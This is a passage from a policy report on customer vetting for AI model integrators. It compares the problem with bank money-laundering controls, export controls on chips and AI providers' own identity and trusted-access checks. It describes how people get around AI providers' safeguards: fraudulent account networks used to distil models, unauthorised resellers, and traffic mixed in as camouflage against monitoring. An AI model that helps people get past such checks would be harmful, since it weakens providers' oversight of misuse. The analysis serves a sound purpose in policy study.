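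Bank reports help investigators as well. According to Europol, a report from a financial intelligence unit often leads to a criminal investigation for corruption, because it lets police follow money through a complex network of companies to an official who can't explain his wealth. The IRS's criminal investigators have said that in more than four in five of the cases they recommend for prosecution, a financial firm had filed some kind of report on a suspect. But that figure doesn't show how many cases began with a report, and many suspects would appear in reports by chance, since American firms file more than 20 million routine reports a year on cash transactions above $10,000.

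This kind of benefit would carry over to integrators fairly well if each firm in the chain kept records of its buyers. The records would have to identify the right person, but they would be useful even if nobody could have used them to predict the crime.

### TD Bank

Monitoring is the hardest step to study by experiment, because researchers can't legally launder money to test whether banks detect it. Prosecutions show how it fails. In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to crimes that included conspiring to launder money. The combined penalties were $3.1 billion, according to Fortune (2024).

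From January 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The IRS describes a compliance programme that "appeared adequate on paper". The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022, even as it launched new products. Executives ordered that the budget should not rise from year to year, although profits and risks both did.

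Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Fortune quotes one manager's email to another: "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." The largest network deposited piles of cash in accounts held in other people's names and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Another moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. Five employees helped the third withdraw money from cash machines in Colombia.

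The bank did not need a better way to detect these customers. Regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly warned it about its monitoring, and staff joked about the results. The penalty was very large, but it came after the bank had saved money for roughly ten years by monitoring too little. A firm that gives a distant, uncertain fine less weight than a certain saving this year may make the same choice, particularly if its managers expect to leave before any fine arrives.

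The bank also let more than $5 billion pass through accounts it had already decided to close. An integrator could make the same mistake if the employee who reviews suspicious subscribers has no power to cut off their access.

### What governments have changed since 2025

American banks must ask corporate customers who owns them, but for most domestic companies they have no federal register to check the answers against. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, which began collecting the reports in January 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

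The EU, by contrast, is tightening its rules. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in July 2025 and is due to supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms directly from 2028. A regulation that applies from July 2027 will replace many of the differing national rules. It keeps the ownership threshold at 25%, but lets the Commission lower it to 15% for riskier kinds of company. The accompanying directive requires the bodies that run ownership registers to verify what companies tell them.

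Verification would fix the well-known problem of false entries in company registers. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found obvious examples in the British register, including a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and major owners in November 2025. It is too early to say whether these checks have made it harder to hide behind a company.

FATF has also changed how it judges countries, and says its new assessments put more weight on results and give countries deadlines for improvement (FATF, 2026). The first report under the new method, on Latvia, found substantial progress since 2018, according to eucrim. *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF rated Italy's defences broadly effective but criticised the country for blocking access to its ownership database, even for law enforcement.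 Pol had complained that FATF's older ratings counted activities and called them outcomes. The new method may partly address this complaint, but diligent supervision and well-run investigations still don't show whether a country has less crime.

### Which weaknesses an integrator would inherit

The failures in banking have several causes, and they would not all carry over equally to the code-security firm and its reseller.

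| Cause | In banking | With the firm and its reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Nominee owners | TD Bank's largest laundering network used accounts in other people's names | Likely, since one company can subscribe on behalf of another |
| Reliance on another firm's check | A bank may accept an intermediary's word about a customer it has never met | Very likely, because the firm doesn't know the reseller's buyers |
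| Exempt intermediaries | American estate agents and lawyers had no duty to check house buyers | Likely if the law covers integrators but leaves out resellers |
| Defensive over-reporting | Banks report weak suspicions to protect themselves | Only if the law requires reports |
| Checks on paper only | TD Bank had a compliance programme but left most transactions unmonitored | Very likely without inspections |

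Reliance on another firm's check is the most serious of these problems for integrators. FATF lets a bank rely on another regulated firm to identify a customer, but the bank remains responsible if the check was bad. The bank therefore has a reason to choose its partners carefully, though it may still see only copies of the documents they collected.

A closer parallel to the reseller is correspondent banking, in which a large bank makes payments for a smaller bank's customers. FATF expects the large bank to judge whether the smaller bank's controls are good enough, but not to identify each of those customers. The large bank can also ask about a payment that looks odd. Some large banks have found this arrangement too risky and stopped serving whole groups of smaller banks. The code-security firm could judge its reseller's controls in the same way, but with less information. It can't look up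 the reseller's record with a banking supervisor, and it can't tell the buyers' requests apart without separate identifiers.

Banks over-report because they may be fined heavily for failing to report a criminal but usually pay nothing for reporting an honest customer. American firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. A reporting duty for integrators could also lead to over-reporting. If 10,000 integrators had 400 customers each and reported 1% of them, the police would receive 40,000 reports. If one customer in 10,000 were a criminal, 99 in 100 of those reports would be about honest customers, even if the integrators reported every criminal. A duty to report only clear evidence of a crime would produce fewer, more useful reports, but some criminals would go unreported.

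Small integrators would be especially at risk of having checks that exist only on paper, since a firm with a dozen employees can buy a compliance manual much more easily than it can hire someone to apply it. An inspector will learn little from reading the manual. The experiments suggest an inexpensive alternative, because they needed little more than a few invented customers, some real companies and many emails. A regulator could apply for the code-security assistant in the name of a company with no plausible claim to the code it wanted to test, once through the firm and once through the reseller, and see whether either asked about that claim.

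## Whether export-control checks on buyers work

A machine tool can make parts for cars or for missiles, so exporters have had to think about their buyers' purposes for decades. Like integrators, exporters hand over something useful, while a bank mostly looks after what the customer already has. Export controls have often made restricted goods slower and more expensive to get, but they have seldom stopped a government or large company that was determined to have them.

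### How a seller becomes responsible for a buyer

American controls start with the item. BIS, the Commerce Department's bureau for export controls, lists restricted goods by their technical features, and an exporter needs a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. These technical descriptions go out of date quickly. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank study of the controls from 2022 to 2024, finds that the first limits on AI chips relied too heavily on how fast chips exchange data with one another and made too little allowance for what a company could do with many weaker chips.

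BIS also keeps a list of companies, institutes and people that need a licence to receive American technology. In one update in December 2024 it added 140 from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. An exporter can search such a list in seconds, but the search won't flag a company founded last week.

End-use controls apply even when neither the goods nor the buyer is listed, if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden purpose, such as building missiles. Knowledge includes awareness that such a purpose is highly probable and, as in the Commerce Department's 2024 cloud proposal, what the exporter deliberately avoids finding out.

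BIS publishes a list of red flags for sellers, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers or a buyer declining the installation and training that normally come with a machine. If there is no red flag, the seller can generally take the buyer's word and has no duty to investigate. If a red flag appears, the seller must clear up the doubt, apply for a licence or drop the sale. Under this standard, the code-security firm could believe a subscriber who said it was testing its own software, until the subscriber submitted code with another company's name in it.

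The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions to a sale that needs a licence. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to consider applications case by case (BIS, 2026). According to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, an applicant must give BIS a list of the customers who will rent the chips remotely, if they or their ultimate parents are in China, Russia or any of six other places. The applicant must also verify that customer checks and physical security are in place, and an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. An integrator with a similar duty would have to give a regulator the names of its reseller's riskier buyers.

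The seller's customers have duties too. American rules apply when a distributor re-exports a listed chip from Malaysia or passes it to someone else inside the country. EU law imposes some of these duties through contracts. Since March 2024, EU exporters of certain sensitive goods, including battlefield electronics, have had to contractually forbid buyers outside a group of partner countries from sending the goods on to Russia.

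In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reversed the burden of proof for factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted one meant for data centres, unless BIS has approved the designer or the factory can rebut the presumption in one of a few permitted ways. BIS narrowed those ways in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A comparable rule would require the code-security firm to presume that a customer who wanted to test a live system was an intruder until the customer produced the owner's permission.

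### When a listed company owns the buyer

A listed company can buy through a subsidiary that is not itself listed. In September 2025 BIS extended many of its licence requirements to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). Exporters must add together the stakes of different listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 25%, the exporter must treat the buyer as listed, but not if the second owns only 15%.

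The exporter still can't ignore that smaller stake. Davis Polk's *BIS Adopts 50% Rule* (2025) says that exporters have an affirmative duty to know who owns the foreign companies they deal with, and that any stake held by a listed party is a red flag. Blank Rome's *BIS Adopts Long-Awaited Affiliate Rule* says that an exporter that finds such a stake must work out its size or, if it can't, get a licence or qualify for an exception. This is much stricter than the usual approach, in which a seller can take the buyer's word unless it has a specific reason for doubt, and it means exporters no longer benefit from not finding out.

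The rule had been in force for only about six weeks when Commerce suspended it for a year, from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Unless Commerce has extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since 10 November 2026. Either way, it gives integrators a precedent for refusing a customer whose ownership they cannot establish. It is weak evidence about whether ownership checks work, because six weeks is too short to measure an effect.

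### Visits to buyers

Paperwork can't prove where a machine is, so BIS also sends officials to visit buyers, either before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive.

The US Government Accountability Office audited the Commerce Department's follow-up visits to buyers in 2004. Over three years Commerce had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern, and had made follow-up visits for 428 of them, or about 6%. The auditors found that officials on these visits often didn't check whether the buyer was keeping to the licence's conditions, and often lacked the technical training to judge this. China also restricted the officials' access.

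Commerce has since made more visits. It completed more than 1,500 in the 2023 fiscal year, then a record, with about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. That is about 125 visits per officer, or one every two working days, although agents from the United States and embassy staff made some of them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in 2024 that a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region through which smugglers were moving AI chips.

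Visits have worked better when refusing one led to penalties. In October 2022, BIS announced that if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, it would put the buyer on a list of unverified companies, and that after another 60 days it could move the buyer to its main list of restricted parties. China's government began arranging more visits, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the unverified list after completing its checks.

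A visit can confirm that a machine is where it should be, but this is of very little help with a chip in a data centre, because the person using it may be in another country.

### Electronics for Russia's weapons

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan and others stopped most sales of advanced electronics to Russia. This was the largest recent test of export controls, and the electronics kept turning up in Russian weapons. That year, researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components. American companies had designed most of them, and many were ordinary parts with civilian uses.

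The Kyiv School of Economics and a sanctions working group at Stanford University used trade records to measure how much was still getting through. From January to October 2023, Russia imported $8.77 billion of a set of "battlefield goods", mostly electronics, which was only 10% less than before the controls. Imports of a broader group of components useful to its military industry fell by 29%, to $22.2 billion.

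Sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates replaced much of the direct trade. Many of the goods came from Western companies' factories in Asia, so they may never have passed through the country whose law restricted them. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose suspiciously after the invasion, but that the increase made up for only a small part of the direct trade Russia had lost.

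The controls had a larger effect on prices. The Bank of Finland found that the price of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while the price of the same goods sold elsewhere rose by 9%. The 10% fall measures value, so the quantity of goods Russia received may have fallen further. If prices across all battlefield goods rose by 40%, Russia would have received about 36% fewer of them (0.9 ÷ 1.4 = 0.64). The true figure is unknown, because the two studies cover different goods and years, and Russia may have begun to buy better versions of some products.

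Buyers also needed time to find new suppliers, so imports dropped sharply in the spring of 2022 and recovered over the following months. A shortage of a few months can matter a great deal to an army at war.

The measure with the clearest effect worked through banks rather than sellers. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment calculated that China's monthly exports to Russia of the most sensitive goods then fell from more than $600 million to about $300 million. A distributor in Hong Kong may not care about American law, but its bank needs access to dollars. This gives some support for putting duties on model providers, though an integrator can switch to an open-weight model more easily than an exporter can do without a bank.

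These findings need adjusting before they are applied to integrators. An 87% surcharge is a burden for a country that buys billions of dollars' worth of electronics, but it would add only $87 to a $100 subscription, which wouldn't discourage an intruder who expected to make $50,000. Delaying the intruder helps more, because a hospital can use the time to repair the flaw he is looking for.

### Smuggled AI chips

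Nobody knows how many advanced AI chips have reached China illegally. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists largely of reported cases, and unreported smuggling may be much larger.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares the chips that leave factories with those the firm can find in data centres outside China, and concludes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. The total covers several years, so it doesn't contradict the estimate for 2024.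 *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) adds that the total leaves out the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits.

The public evidence comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap is much weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that travels legally through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are unrestricted.

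The prices of servers moving through Indonesia and Malaysia are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divide the servers' total value by their number and get $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical of servers full of AI chips but rare for ordinary ones. They put the trade visible in public statistics at roughly $11 billion or more in 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its underlying data, so outsiders can't easily check the larger estimate, but the prices at least make large-scale smuggling hard to dismiss.

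Prosecutions have covered only part of the smuggling. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the current administration has charged 17 people in six separate investigations of chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. In one case, a Texas businessman and his company admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the middle estimate of the number smuggled in a single year. A firm that judges its risk by the number of prosecutions might well decide to break the rules.

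Companies can also rent chips, which was mostly legal until recently. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the Chinese company iFlytek, which American rules barred from buying Nvidia's A100 chips, rented access to them through other firms. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

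This is a serious failure if the controls were meant to keep the chips from Chinese companies altogether, but less clearly so if they were meant to slow those companies down. The companies would probably have bought many more chips in an open market, and a company that has to smuggle pays more, waits longer and can't get the manufacturer's help when something breaks. No published estimate shows how much computing power China would have had without the controls, so the size of the leak alone isn't enough to judge how well the controls worked.

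### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Grunewald reports that it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of deals worth $12 billion. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China itself.

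The Departments of Commerce and Justice have confirmed an outline of the case. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia added the company to its "no sell" list. That month American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no report of charges against either Megaspeed or Nvidia by 11 November 2026.

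Much of the rest is disputed or unproven. Grunewald says that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials on the case before the Justice Department took it over, while the joint statement presents the transfer as a normal step. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. A broader worry is that a seller may be too close to a valuable client to check it properly.

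According to the confirmed facts, the state noticed the problem first, and Nvidia stopped supplying about a month after investigators asked for its records. Nvidia could act quickly once it had a reason to. But by then it had already sold billions of dollars' worth of servers, which a seller can't take back the way it can close an account.

Megaspeed also illustrates the limits of an inspection. If the agents had found every chip in its rack in Singapore, that would have cleared the company of smuggling those chips. It would not have prevented the company from renting them to Alibaba, a practice American law had not clearly forbidden.

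### The November 2026 rule

BIS's own advice on cloud services in 2009 and 2014 left rented computing power outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes renting as the easiest option by 2026 for companies that couldn't buy the chips. In August, a US agency began to map how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

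The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips. It is an interim final rule, so BIS enforces it while taking comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Of all export rules, it is the closest to what a vetting law for integrators would look like, because it covers firms that sell the use of computing power without handing over a chip.

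Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to the companies covered. Morrison Foerster notes that a later change of use can also require a licence, for example if a data centre buys chips for local customers and then rents them to a Chinese company. This can apply even if whoever holds the chips by then had no part in the original sale.

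**The ultimate parent.** The rule covers companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, and their subsidiaries elsewhere. If a Shenzhen company owns a Cayman Islands holding company that owns a firm in Singapore, the rule covers the Singapore firm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first used this test for chip sales in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In May 2026 it confirmed that the test applies to subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The new rule, as Johnson quotes it, requires data centres to look into "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in those countries.

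Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* implies the same figure by equating 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or H200s, which would fill 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, or about 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

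An order of 760 H100s is large for a start-up but small for a leading AI company. Running at 40% of their top speed, the chips would take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training computation at which EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk.

**Linked data centres.** The rule adds together the chips a customer rents in different data centres if the centres work as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. This stops a customer from staying below the threshold by renting 400 chips in each of two linked centres. The rule also seems to add together chips rented to different customers. If a Japanese data centre rents 400 H200s to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Shenzhen company and 300 to a company in Macau, it is at about 11.1 million units, and renting another 58 to either of them would take it over the threshold.

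A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to such companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also includes claims about whether some earlier rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster call those claims contestable. Operators who relied on the agency's 2009 and 2014 advice have reason to feel badly treated.

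The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements.

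Suppliers reacted to the rule within weeks. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro held back orders, and that banks froze loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. If the reports are right, the rule has interrupted a trade that years of red-flag guidance did not. Some of the interrupted business was presumably honest, and it is too early to tell whether the rest has ended or will continue by another route. One possible route is through the United States, where Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act might close that route. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means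 for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

### What integrators could take from the rule

The rule is demanding, but it mainly requires facts that data centres can look up. A company's ultimate parent usually appears in registers and accounts, and a data centre knows how many chips each tenant rents. Data centres usually don't have to find out what a tenant uses the chips for, but they do if they want to rely on the exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

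The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier *AI Diffusion Rule* would have gone further in checking customers' purposes. Firms that rented out computing power would have been expected to ask some customers whether they meant to export the model they were training. They would also have been expected to treat training a very large model for a company from an embargoed country as a red flag, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains. The government never enforced the rule and formally scrapped most of it in November, including the control-list entry for the most powerful models' weights.

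Suppose a legislature applied the design of the November rule to models. A provider would need a licence to supply an integrator that it knew would serve companies from certain countries. The code-security firm would have to find the ultimate parent companies of its 400 subscribers, which would be tedious but possible. It would also need to know about the reseller's buyers. These checks would be far easier than establishing the nationality of every individual user, which the government's June 2026 order to Anthropic required.

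The rule's threshold, like Egan and Heim's, would miss an intruder, because he may need only one good answer. Searching for his ultimate parent company wouldn't help much either, since he may have no company at all, or a legitimate American one. The design is much better suited to a law that keeps a hostile state's companies away from AI than to one that keeps criminals away from it.

Export controls leak for several reasons, most of which integrators would also face.

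| Cause | In export control | In access to models |
|---|---|---|
| New shell companies | Officials can't list a company that doesn't exist yet | A banned customer can return under another company's name |
| Resale in a third country | The first buyer is acceptable but a later one isn't | A reseller's buyers present the same problem |
| Remote use | Before November 2026, companies could rent chips that they couldn't buy | Customers use hosted models remotely by design, so a law would have to cover the service itself |
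| Ownership below the threshold | A listed company can own 49% of a buyer | Relevant if a provider excludes customers by ownership, but not to a lone criminal |
| Wilful ignorance | A seller doesn't ask, although the law may treat this as knowledge | An integrator doesn't look at its logs, and most AI laws attach no penalty |

Wilful ignorance is the easiest of these to fix by law. A legislature could copy the definition of knowledge and the 50% rule's bar on unlicensed sales when the buyer's ownership stays unclear. Resale is harder to fix, because the first seller's questions become less useful the further a product travels, and Russia's suppliers were often several sales away from the manufacturer. An integrator has one advantage over a chip manufacturer, which receives nothing back from its chips once they are sold. The integrator's reseller has to use the same servers for every answer,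 so requests from each buyer could carry a separate identifier.

A smuggled chip will also go on working for years. An intruder who gets through an integrator's checks loses the assistant as soon as the integrator or provider closes his account, and keeps only what he has already learned. An integrator who wrongly approves a customer therefore does less harm than an exporter who does, as long as someone notices the mistake afterwards.

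## Whether AI companies' own customer checks hold

AI companies now check some of their customers, mostly without being legally required to. The checks have exposed large frauds, including at least one still in progress. They have been much less effective at keeping determined users out, because unauthorised resellers can replace a closed account within hours. Most checks also cover only the integrator, not the integrator's customers.

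### What providers check

The simplest check is on location. Providers list the countries they serve, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere, so Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any firm, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region such as China. Anthropic's reason was that such firms may have to share data with their governments or cooperate with intelligence services. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public rule of its kind from a major American AI firm and reported that it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

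In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studies unauthorised resale in China. Anthropic uses these checks only for "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

OpenAI may compare a business's details with official registration or tax records and screen it for risk, according to its *API Organization Verification*. One person can verify only one account or organisation. A customer that fails keeps its existing access, so the check only controls who gets new products.

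The companies check most thoroughly before they relax a model's safeguards for security or biology work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels, and applicants need more evidence for each one:

- For defensive work, individuals and organisations prove their identity and describe what they do. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- For authorised break-in testing, only organisations can apply. A small testing firm without public accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.
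- For testing critical systems such as power grids, Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and normally allows at most 25 users.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a defensive and an offensive level. OpenAI requires individuals to pass an identity check and to sign in with a physical security key, which makes an approved account harder to steal. The offensive level is open only to organisations. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an institution to have a research purpose that fits its mission, to have controls against misuse by its staff, and to notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse.

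In these programmes, the companies ask for much better evidence than a paragraph about intended use. A year-old testing firm with certified staff is much harder to fake than a stated purpose. OpenAI still doesn't expect its cyber checks to prevent all misuse, and there seem to be no public figures on how many dishonest applicants either company has turned away.

### Where the checks stop

The table shows how far each check extends when the account belongs to an integrator.

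| Check | Whom the provider examines | What happens with the integrator's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's region and ownership rules | Companies that hold accounts | The integrator has to keep out the ones Anthropic excludes |
| Anthropic's photo checks | Some individuals, and people acting for a business | No check |
| OpenAI's organisation verification | The business, a person acting for it, or both | No check |
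| Anthropic's cyber programme | The applicant | They apply to Anthropic themselves, or use a product that Anthropic has approved |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | The applicant | No access, except through an approved partner |
| OpenAI's biology programme | The organisation and its planned uses | No separate check; only uses in the approved application |

An analyst told IT Brew that OpenAI verifies the organisation but not its individual users (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025). The code-security firm could therefore pass with its own documents, without mentioning its 400 subscribers.

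The cyber programmes deal with an integrator's customers mainly by limiting what they can do. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff use Claude on a customer's behalf and hand over finished work. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, and it approves each product separately. OpenAI's similar partner programme gives customers either selected results inside a product or the work of the partner's trained staff. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains why OpenAI might restrict its more permissive models on other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using them and why.

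To use a model with relaxed safeguards, the code-security firm would have to redesign its assistant so that subscribers could only upload code and receive a report in a fixed format. The reseller's buyers would face the same limits, so the redesign would reduce the risk from people nobody had identified. But an intruder who uploaded the hospital's code would still get a list of its flaws.

Anthropic can also check an integrator's customers directly. On outside platforms that run on Claude, a customer can get an enrolment link from the platform and then prove its identity and purpose to Anthropic. This is practical for a few hundred security teams, but not for every user of a shop's chatbot.

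Under *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic verifies the head of an academic laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. This is reasonable for a laboratory, where the head knows everyone, but less so for a reseller, which may never have met its buyers.

### Copying campaigns

The largest frauds that providers have disclosed involve distillation, or copying a model by training another on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

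The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could reach, so many of them may have looked ordinary. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, and attributed them to particular laboratories partly through technical records and information from other companies.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This is good evidence that monitoring can work, although detection didn't end the campaign at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic was evidently still serving at least some of the campaign's accounts, either because it hadn't found them all or because it was watching them.

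Other providers have similar complaints. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. It also reports that Google had seen attempts to copy its models increase over a year.

In June 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese technology group Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). Four months earlier, Anthropic said it had strengthened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. If the alleged campaign came afterwards, the stronger checks did not stop it, but some or all of it may have come before.

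The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for export controls against China. Outsiders can't easily check the figures because the providers hold the records. The totals include only the fraud that providers found, so a rise could mean more fraud or better detection.

### A market of ordinary users

Qian thinks the trade behind these campaigns is much larger than Anthropic and a White House memo of April 2026 suggest. Both describe networks of false accounts as tools that a few laboratories use to copy American models. Qian describes a market where professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and businesses in China buy access to those models.

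Anthropic found a single network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests, and interpreted the mixing as camouflage. Qian's account suggests that those unrelated customers may be the network's ordinary business. If so, deterring three laboratories would leave much of the market in place.

Nobody has measured the market's size. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026. This may partly reflect users in China whose requests appear to come from Singapore, but the city's wealth and many technology companies could also help explain it. Qian also says she could still use Claude from mainland China without having to show an identity document.

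Unauthorised resellers typically charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Export controls made electronics more expensive for Russia, but these checks haven't visibly raised the price of Claude in China.

The low price is misleading, though, because resellers often substitute another model for the one advertised. Qian reports that Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security audited 17 resale services and found this at many of them. On a medical benchmark, the models that sellers labelled as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00%, while Gemini 2.5 from Google scored 83.82%. If a buyer pays 10% of the official price and only one request in four reaches the right model, each genuine answer costs 40% of the official price, and the buyer can't tell which answers are genuine.

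Buyers also give up their privacy, because a reseller can keep every prompt and answer that passes through its servers. Some Chinese developers say resellers make their real profit by selling these records, but Qian could not verify how common such sales are.

Sellers who substitute a weaker model accidentally give the public some protection, because a person looking for a restricted capability may not get it. A patient intruder could still test several sellers until one supplied the genuine model.

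### What resale does to monitoring and bans

A provider can still read and refuse requests that arrive through an unauthorised reseller, so safeguards that depend only on a request's content keep working. But the provider sees the reseller's account and location instead of the user's, so it can't easily tell who is asking, link one person's requests, or keep that person out.

AI companies can detect some misuse by comparing accounts. Qian cites an Anthropic system called Clio, which looks for patterns across many conversations. It found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. But spam is repetitive, and Qian expects such a system to do worse against someone who carefully makes each request look innocent.

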